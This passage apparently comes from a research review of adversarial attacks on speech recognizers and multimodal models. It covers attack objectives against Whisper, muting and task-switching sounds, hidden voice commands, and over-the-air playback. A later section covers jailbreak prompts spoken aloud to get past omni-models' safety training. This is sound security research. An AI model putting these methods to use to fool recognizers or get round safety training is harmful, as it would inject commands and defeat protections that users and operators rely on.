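| Universal, made on wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.58% |

No combination raised Whisper's error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points. In the three seconds with noise, the median error rate was zero for every attack and setting.

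The paper attributes Whisper's resistance to its architecture rather than to the design of any one attack. That is plausible, but the four attacks have a lot in common. Three use wav2vec 2.0 as the source, three use the same kind of generator, and all add noise of the same strength to only three seconds of each recording. They are also fairly weak on CTC recognizers, so Whisper may not need a special design to resist them. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of Whisper's much larger and more varied training data.

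Whisper's use of earlier words in decoding and its different audio input are better explanations than its 30-second window, which the paper also suggests as a possible reason. The window lets the decoder use clean speech from before and after the noise, but wav2vec 2.0's Transformer also relates each moment to the whole utterance, so it had the same clean speech available. Testing a CTC recognizer that reads a spectrogram would help distinguish between the first two explanations.

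Whisper has no such resistance to attacks made on Whisper itself. Two of the four public models that Nafez and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments were versions of Whisper, so an encoder-decoder design doesn't protect a recognizer from an attacker who has the checkpoint it was fine-tuned from.

### Speech resynthesized to fool Whisper

The attack in the other study, *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alters speech features and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. The features come from WavLM, a self-supervised encoder related to HuBERT. With E for the encoder, V for the vocoder and y for the correct transcript, the attack solves

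minimize log P(y | V(E(x) + δ)) + R(δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖E(x)‖,

where P is the probability that Whisper-small gives to the correct transcript. R penalizes features that jump from moment to moment and sound energy above 6,000 Hz, both of which tend to produce audible artifacts. The search takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording on one GPU.

The resulting recordings gave Whisper-small a word error rate of 75.43%, compared with 4.75% for the originals. The rate was 52.96% on Whisper-large, 42.12% on a wav2vec 2.0 CTC recognizer and 39.80% on a HuBERT CTC recognizer. Transfer from Whisper-small to Whisper-large is cross-checkpoint transfer, and moving to a different design as well lowered the error rate by only another 11 to 13 percentage points.

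Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, and they judged 86% of the original and altered pairs to be indistinguishable. The recognizers' errors therefore don't come from the speech being unintelligible.

Resynthesis alone explains little of the damage to Whisper-small. When the researchers removed the attack term from the objective, the word error rate was only 6.6%. But this figure presumably applies to Whisper-small, and the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT recognizers may make more errors on resynthesized speech. A fair control would test each target on the same recordings resynthesized without an attack.

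### Why the two results differ

The two studies tested transfer in opposite directions, one from CTC recognizers to Whisper and the other from Whisper to CTC recognizers. But direction can't fully explain the difference in their results. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also tested several attacks that add noise to the waveform, again made on Whisper-small, and most of these transferred poorly to the CTC recognizers, as noise had in the other direction.

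The kind of alteration probably matters more. Resynthesis can change pronunciation-like details throughout a recording and still sound like speech, and any recognizer has to interpret those details. The effect of added noise depends on how sensitive a particular recognizer is to small changes in the waveform. The resynthesis attack also had the complete recording and its transcript, while the live attack had to act on a few seconds of speech.

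WavLM may have helped the attack on the CTC recognizers in particular. The attack searches for changes in the features of WavLM, a self-supervised encoder, and both CTC targets are built on similar encoders. Although the error signal came from Whisper, the 42.12% therefore does not isolate transfer from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0.

The attacks' goals don't explain the difference, since both were designed only to cause wrong transcripts. Neither result shows how easily an attacker could make a recognizer of another design output a chosen sentence. Running the resynthesis attack on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer and playing the results to Whisper could show whether the difference comes from the direction of transfer or the attack method.

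### Defenses against resynthesized speech

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested the attack against eight defenses on Whisper-small, four of them forms of adversarial training and four of them preprocessing methods. The table compares the attack with VMI-FGSM, which adds noise to the waveform and was the strongest attack of that kind against most of the defenses.

| Defense | No attack | VMI-FGSM | Resynthesis attack |
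|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 78.84% | 75.43% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.70–5.86% | 30.29–39.14% | 67.23–71.26% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45% | 42.04% | 68.39% |
| WaveGuard, which transforms the audio | 6.76% | 55.36% | 57.03% |
| AudioPure | 6.17% | 42.38% | 70.86% |
| PVP Vote, another preprocessing method | 4.80% | 78.34% | 78.60% |

Most of the defenses weakened the noise attack much more than the resynthesis attack. WaveGuard left the two about equally strong, and PVP Vote gave almost no protection against either. The noise attack did no better than the resynthesis attack against any defense, even though its recordings sounded worse. They scored 2.5 out of 5 on an automatic quality rating, compared with 3.5 for the resynthesized speech and 3.7 for the originals.

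The adversarial training results also measure same-checkpoint transfer. The attacker used the public Whisper-small, and the defended recognizers were presumably versions of it with further training. The attack remained almost as effective after this training. But the training used added noise, not resynthesized speech, so the results don't show how well a recognizer could learn to resist this attack if it were trained on such speech.

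### Earlier attacks that did reach Whisper

Jin and colleagues' 2025 attack on speech recognizers shows that perturbations from a CTC recognizer can reach Whisper if they are loud enough. The source was DeepSpeech2, an older recognizer trained with a CTC loss. To an existing attack's loss, they added a term that makes the altered recording resemble speech of the attacker's sentence:

L = L_attack + 180 · [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t))].

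E is one of the lower layers of WavLM, x_t is a recording of the attacker's sentence, and cos measures how similar the two sets of features are. The attacker needs no access to the target recognizer. Lower layers helped transfer more than higher ones.

The attack is designed to produce a particular sentence, but on other recognizers it counted as successful if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong. The table shows the success rates of three existing attacks on 200 recordings, first without and then with the added term.

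| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26.0% → 62.0% | 29.5% → 60.0% | 8.84 → 8.83 dB |
| Y&S | 22.0% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60.0% | 7.62 → 8.06 dB |
| FAAG | 5.0% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41.0% | 10.5% → 42.0% | 15.00 → 13.07 dB |

The added term clearly helped the C&W and Y&S attacks, since they improved without louder noise. In FAAG, the noise energy rose by more than half, which may account for part of the gain.

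All of this noise was very loud. At 8.83 dB, it had about 13% of the energy of the speech, or 130 times as much as at 30 dB. All three improved attacks scored below 2 out of 5 on automatic ratings of sound quality. The researchers report no results for random noise at the same level, so poor audio alone may have caused some of the errors. They leave improving the transfer of chosen sentences to future work.

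In 2024, Fang and colleagues did make chosen commands transfer to recognizers of a different design, using the attack that hides a faint synthetic voice in music. Their four source recognizers were small and all different from Whisper. All ten of their commands worked on every version of Whisper they tried, from the base model to large-v3. The average success rate over their targets was 81.25% with only one source recognizer and 98.75% with two.

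A command counted as successful if at least one altered recording produced it exactly, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that every recording worked. The researchers also noticed that more accurate recognizers seemed easier to attack, and suggested that these recognizers are better at detecting subtle perturbations. One would expect this pattern if the recognizers were transcribing the hidden voice. In the listening test, people using headphones reported hearing speech in 46.32% of cases and recognized 22.63% of the commands after two hearings.

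Given these results, Whisper's decoder probably does not block every attack made on a recognizer of a different design. The decoder apparently corrects small local disturbances but not loud noise throughout a recording, and it may well transcribe a faint voice.

### Sounds made for Whisper's decoder

The decoder also allows attacks that have no direct equivalent on a CTC recognizer. Whisper stops transcribing when it produces an end-of-text token. *Muting Whisper* (2024) introduced a 0.64-second sound that makes it produce this token immediately. The same sound can be played before any speech, and it made Whisper return an empty transcript in more than 97% of tests. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) found that, on smaller Whisper models, the sound could be made less audible and keep most of its effect.

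The muting sound works on different datasets, and training it on several Whisper models at once makes it effective on more than one of them. But the attack is specific to Whisper, and *Muting Whisper* suggests transcribing the same audio with several different models as a defense. Adversarial training also worked as a defense in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, lowering Whisper-small's word error rate under the muting sound from 99.52% to about 6%, almost the same as without an attack.

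Raina and Gales used a similar sound to change the task. Whisper-medium was set to transcribe French, and the sound made it translate the speech into English instead. They searched for a sound x̃ that maximizes

P(English translation | x̃ followed by x, T = transcribe)

over many training recordings. Their success measure was the average probability, according to a language-detection program, that the output was in English:

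| Length of the sound | Amplitude limit | Probability of English |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% |

Digital recordings usually contain values between −1 and 1, so the strongest setting had practically no limit on loudness. For a given recording, the attack either switched the task completely or had no effect, probably because the first few tokens determine the decoder's output language and later tokens follow them. The strongest setting also worked on German, Russian and Korean, with probabilities above 95%, though the translations were worse than Whisper's ordinary ones.

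Raina and Gales made and tested each sound on the same model, so their results don't measure transfer between models. The experiment does show that a decoder's reliance on earlier tokens can help an attacker who controls the beginning of the output.

### Playback through the air

Most of these experiments passed sound files directly to the recognizer. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone change the sound, which can destroy the adversarial perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* leaves playback to future work, even though its attack is meant for live speech.

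*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports the best result for an attack that uses a pre-trained encoder. The researchers played 100 altered recordings through a loudspeaker, recorded them with smartphones and measured a word error rate of 78.23%. Unaltered speech gave 7.45% under the same procedure, so playback itself caused few errors. The paper doesn't name the target recognizer for this test, but the similar rate of 75.43% on Whisper-small without playback suggests it was that model. If so, the test shows that the attack survives playback but doesn't show that it transfers to another recognizer.

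Making a recognizer output a chosen sentence is harder when the audio is played aloud. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, attacked a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer with full access to its weights. So that the perturbation would work in real rooms, he simulated its echoes in more than 700 virtual rooms at every step of the optimization. The best perturbation produced the exact target text in four of ten playbacks, with an average word error rate of 9% against that text. Without the room simulation, no playback succeeded. The best perturbation took 11.5 hours to compute and sounded like noise.

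Ten playbacks of one sound are too few to estimate a success rate well. The result also gives little reason to expect an attack to succeed without the recognizer's weights, because the sound would have to work both after playback and on a different model from the one it was made on.

Fang and colleagues had much more success with their hidden voices. Their 100% success rate on voice-controlled devices came from tests of Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, with the loudspeaker about 10 centimeters away in a quiet office. They made ten recordings for each command and played each up to three times, and on average 6.6 of the ten worked. But they didn't use a self-supervised encoder or report results from across a room or with background noise.

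### Filtering, compression and commercial services

Simple filters gave little protection against the hidden voices. When Fang and colleagues reduced the sampling rate to 10 kHz, which removes high frequencies, an average of 9.5 of the ten commands still worked across four online services. When they smoothed the waveform, the average was at least 9.75. These filters are meant to preserve speech, so a faint voice should survive them better than noise that depends on the waveform's exact values.

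Nafez and colleagues report that processing the audio before recognition often fails to help against attacks made on a public model and used on its fine-tuned versions, and can reduce accuracy on clean speech. No one appears to have tested compression, such as MP3 or the codecs used for phone calls, against any of the attacks in this section. This would be useful to test because compression discards sounds that people are unlikely to notice, which may include quiet perturbations.

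Fang and colleagues' commands worked on four online services, run by Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. OpenAI's service ran the public Whisper large-v2 at the time, so its model was known. The other three companies don't disclose their recognizers' designs, so it is unclear whether the results on their services show same-checkpoint, cross-checkpoint or cross-architecture transfer.

Attacks that use pre-trained encoders have caused transcription errors on commercial services, both in Jin and colleagues' tests on Alibaba and iFlytek and in the T-SemAttack tests. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which proposes perturbations to protect speakers' privacy, also reports high success on four commercial services. Three competing methods worked well on only some of the four. The resynthesis attack has no published results on commercial services. None of these studies reports that a perturbation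 computed on a pre-trained encoder made a commercial service or voice assistant output a chosen command.

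## What carries over between text and speech

"Cross-modal transfer" can mean three different things for these attacks. First, the same method may work in both media, so that disturbing a public text or speech encoder harms the systems built on it. Second, one altered recording may affect a chain of models, in which a recognizer transcribes it and a sentiment classifier mislabels the transcript. Third, one alteration may act through a single model that accepts both text and audio. Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. Using the same method on different inputs doesn't count as transfer under the definition of Gu and colleagues, which requires the same altered input to fool two models.

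### The same method in both media

No published study appears to have built a sentiment classifier and a speech recognizer from one pre-trained model and attacked both. The closest is Wu and colleagues' attack on frozen speech encoders, which harmed both emotion recognition and transcription, but both tasks used audio as input. Any other comparison has to rely on separate studies of text and speech.

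Attacks computed on the encoder alone have worked better against speech systems that keep the encoder frozen than against fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers. On those classifiers, Xu and colleagues' triggers worked only slightly better than random words. Fine-tuning explains part of the difference.

The form of the input probably also affects whether an attack transfers. Five seconds of speech at the usual 16,000 samples per second gives an attacker 80,000 numbers to adjust. A 12-word sentence with 50 possible substitutes for each word gives 600 ways to replace one word and 165,000 ways to replace two. The greater freedom in audio makes it easy to change the source encoder's features, but also easy to exploit quirks that no other encoder shares.

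Text and speech also differ in what reaches the encoder. Two text classifiers receive the same tokens from an altered review if they share a tokenizer, and different ones otherwise. This fits the finding that, among 63 text classifiers, tokenization affected transfer most. Audio goes through no step that makes inputs identical or drops a small change entirely.

With full access to DeepSpeech, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) produced any chosen transcript from any recording with 100% success, so a speech recognizer's huge choice of outputs does not in itself prevent an attack. Attacks become difficult when they have to transfer. Untargeted results are hard to compare between text and speech, because *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) observes that untargeted attacks on recognizers often cause only spelling errors. A 40% word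 error rate may therefore be less harmful than a 40% rate of flipped sentiment labels.

One measure that Gu and colleagues describe partly avoids this problem. It divides the change that a transferred attack causes in the target's output by the change that a direct attack causes:

α = ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ_source)) / ℓ(f(x), f(x + δ_target)),

where f is the target model, ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, and the subscripts show which model the attacker used to make the perturbation. Using word error rates for ℓ, Wu and colleagues' perturbations made on HuBERT score 0.29 against wav2vec 2.0. A text study could compute the same ratio for flipped labels if it ran both attacks on one classifier with the same limit on replaced words.

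The limits on the alterations also differ, even among speech studies. *Audio Adversarial Examples* caps the loudness of the noise at every moment, while *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* uses a signal-to-noise ratio for the whole recording, which allows a loud burst if the rest is quiet. For T-SemAttack, Zhang and colleagues assume a defender who can detect the noise. Word replacements may likewise be plainly visible, whereas most audio attacks are meant to be inaudible.

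### From a wrong transcript to a wrong sentiment label

Suppose a recognizer gets each word wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others, and the sentiment of a review rests on two words. The chance that it gets at least one of them wrong is

1 − 0.8² = 36%.

A transcription error in a sentiment word may not flip the label. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious" and the recognizer transcribes this as "doll and tedious", the classifier can still use "tedious". If the label flips only when both words are lost, and each has an independent 20% chance of being lost, the chance of a flip is 0.2² = 4%. Even losing both words may leave a neutral sentence rather than a positive one.

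Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Sentiment Word Aware Multimodal Refinement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with ASR Errors*, counted how often speech recognizers replaced a sentiment word with another word in CMU-MOSI, a collection of film reviews on video. This happened in 10.6%, 17.6% or 26.5% of the utterances, depending on the recognizer. In one of them, "I was really upset about it" became "I was really set about it".

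They then gave the transcripts to a sentiment model that also uses the speaker's voice and face. When the transcripts came from the recognizer that made such errors in 17.6% of utterances, the model misclassified 29.9% of the affected utterances and 15.8% of the others. If the wrong word caused the whole difference, it added only about 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The effect may be smaller, since speech that is hard to transcribe may also be hard to classify. It could be larger for a classifier that uses only the transcript, because there are no facial or vocal cues to offset the wrong word.

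In *ASR-GLUE*, Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested the chain without those extra clues. Six people read film-review sentences from SST aloud, a recognizer built with Kaldi transcribed them, and BERT and three similar models classified the transcripts. The word error rate rose from 18.35% with little background noise to 34.86% with the most, and all four classifiers became less accurate as the noise increased. The noise affected human listeners less, so the audio still conveyed sentiment that the chain had lost.

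The paper is less clear about the effect of the speaker. Feng and colleagues say that BERT was 27% to 32% more accurate on one speaker than on another. But the two speakers' word error rates also differed by 27 to 32 percentage points at the three noise levels, so the range may describe recognition errors rather than BERT's accuracy.

Both studies measured ordinary errors, which affect words regardless of their sentiment. An attacker could concentrate the noise on "dull" and "tedious" and do more harm with a lower word error rate. To control the label, the attacker would want the recognizer to output a favorable word instead, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error but easier than forcing a whole sentence. The experiments on DeepSpeech suggest that such attacks might sometimes transfer, since up to 40% of attacks made on one copy succeeded on another when the target text was already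 the recognizer's second choice. Those experiments didn't include a sentiment classifier.

### Altered text read aloud

The chain can also start with text. An attacker alters a review to fool a text classifier, a person or a speech synthesizer reads it aloud, and a recognizer transcribes it for the classifier. This removes many misspellings. "Terible" sounds like "terrible", so a recognizer that has learned standard spelling will write "terrible". It will also correct "grate" to "great" if it uses context to choose between words that sound alike. A typing error that changes the pronunciation may be transcribed as a different word, but the attacker can't rely on the recognizer to reproduce the spelling that fooled the classifier.

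Word substitutions are more likely to carry over. If the attacker replaced "tedious" with "lengthy", the reader says "lengthy" and an accurate recognizer transcribes it. At the 20% error rate above, two substitutes would both survive 64% of the time, and ten would all survive 11% of the time, so attacks on short reviews that need only one or two replacements should carry over best. An attack may still work after losing some substitutes, and a new recognition error could help or hurt it.

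### Sentiment models that use words and voice

Some sentiment models take words, voice and video as separate inputs. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) altered one input at a time on CMU-MOSI, with full access to the model. They could replace one word per sentence or change each audio feature value by up to 0.8. The table below shows how often the model correctly chose between positive and negative.

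| Attacked input | Standard model | Model trained without that input | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | not applicable | 82.0% |
| Text | 39.5% | 69.8% | 66.1% |
| Audio | 56.9% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Video | 51.2% | 73.4% | 69.9% |

The model hardly needed the audio, since a version trained without it was almost as accurate. Yet altering the audio while leaving the words intact lowered the standard model's accuracy by 23 percentage points. Altering one word per sentence lowered accuracy more, but the limits on the two kinds of change aren't comparable, and we can't tell from a change of 0.8 in the audio features how loud the altered speech would be.

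The audio attack also left the text input unchanged. In a deployed system, the text usually comes from a recognizer that transcribes the same recording, so one perturbation might corrupt both inputs. The experiment may therefore understate the effect an audio attack could have.

The defended model has an extra network that tries to identify the input that is inconsistent with the others, so that the model can ignore it. This defense helped in every case, but the defended model never matched one trained without the attacked input. When Yang and colleagues replaced the extra network with a random guess, accuracy was 74.5% under the audio attack and 63.0% under the text attack. Much of the protection therefore came from training the model on altered inputs rather than from detecting the altered one.

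They tested transfer only on another task, recognizing actions in kitchen videos. They trained an audio-only classifier on a pre-trained audio encoder, altered sounds to fool it, and gave those sounds to a model that combined audio with video and motion. The combined model's accuracy on verbs fell from 59.0% to 1.5%. The two models presumably shared the encoder's weights. If so, the attack transferred between models built from the same checkpoint, without the attacker knowing how the second model combined its inputs. A sentiment model may react differently because its text input is so informative.

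*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) avoids the problem of incompatible limits by altering features instead of words and sounds, which puts text and speech on a common scale. However, there may be no sentence or recording that produces the altered features. On CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of sentiment videos, the paper found that some inputs were much more vulnerable than others, and that attacks worked better when they concentrated on those.

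### One model with both a text and an audio input

Omni-models such as Qwen3-Omni process text and audio with one language model. An audio encoder turns speech into vectors in the same space as the vectors for written words. If a spoken sentence and its written form produce similar vectors, a text that misleads the model should also mislead it when spoken.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, state this as a bound. Let δ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's internal features for spoken and written versions of the same prompts. This measure of how much two distributions differ is zero when they are identical. For any set U of outputs,

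|P_audio(U) − P_text(U)| ≤ √(δ/2).

At δ = 0.02, the probability of a given kind of output can change by at most 10 percentage points. At δ = 2 or more, the bound is at least 100 points, so it allows any change.

They tested the idea on prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, comparing written prompts with versions read by a speech synthesizer. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three kinds of prompts and two models. The last column is calculated from the bound.

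| Model and prompts | Written | Spoken | Divergence | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, A | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, C | 0.62 | 0.36 | 3.33 | no limit |
| InteractiveOmni, A | 0.83 | 0.35 | 3.40 | no limit |
| InteractiveOmni, B | 0.94 | 0.33 | 3.13 | no limit |
| InteractiveOmni, C | 0.68 | 0.21 | 3.37 | no limit |

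The prompts often carried over from text to speech, but on InteractiveOmni the spoken versions lost more than half of their effect. Type C prompts also did worse when spoken on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to speech synthesis distorting the prompts' formatting, much as it removes misspellings. The divergence only roughly predicts how much effect a prompt loses. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, types B and C lost about the same amount, although the divergence was 15 times as large for C.

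Chen and colleagues also argue that transfer from text to audio is guaranteed when a system transcribes speech and passes the transcript to a language model. This holds only if the transcript matches the written prompt. If the recognizer corrects a misspelling or gets a word wrong, the language model receives a different text.

Similar content can have very different effects depending on how it enters the model. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tried to make models give the same wrong answer through a text prompt, speech or writing on the screen. For questions about audio, the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B succeeded 72.31% of the time through the text prompt, 46.17% through writing on the screen and 34.93% through speech. For questions about images, speech was again the least effective, at 24.27% compared with 58.69% for the text prompt.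 In a second test, though, writing on the screen worked best on two of the three Gemini models.

All of these attacks use readable or audible words. Computed perturbations are harder to carry over, because an attacker can't add a few thousandths to a written sentence or play a changed token as a sound. The attacker has to connect the media through features instead. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) first converts the attacker's chosen input into the same medium as the image or sound under attack, then alters that image or sound until its features match those of the converted input. Ziv and colleagues similarly synthesized a spoken command before matching its features. Matching audio to audio avoids the remaining gap between a model's features for text and for sound, but the perturbation itself never crosses from one medium to the other.

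Perturbing only the audio can still corrupt answers that draw on several inputs. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that process sound, video and text, and found that disturbing the audio encoder's features worked better than attacking the output or the layers between the two. The perturbations transferred poorly to other models. Those made on VideoLLaMA2 succeeded 10.27% of the time on that model, 4.61% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.62% on Qwen3-Omni.

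*SoundBreak*'s conclusion that attacks on an encoder's features don't transfer across architectures is too general, because its attack failed nine times out of ten even on its own source model and so had little effect to transfer. T-SemAttack fooled recognizers with no known link to its source encoders, though the noise it added was clearly audible.
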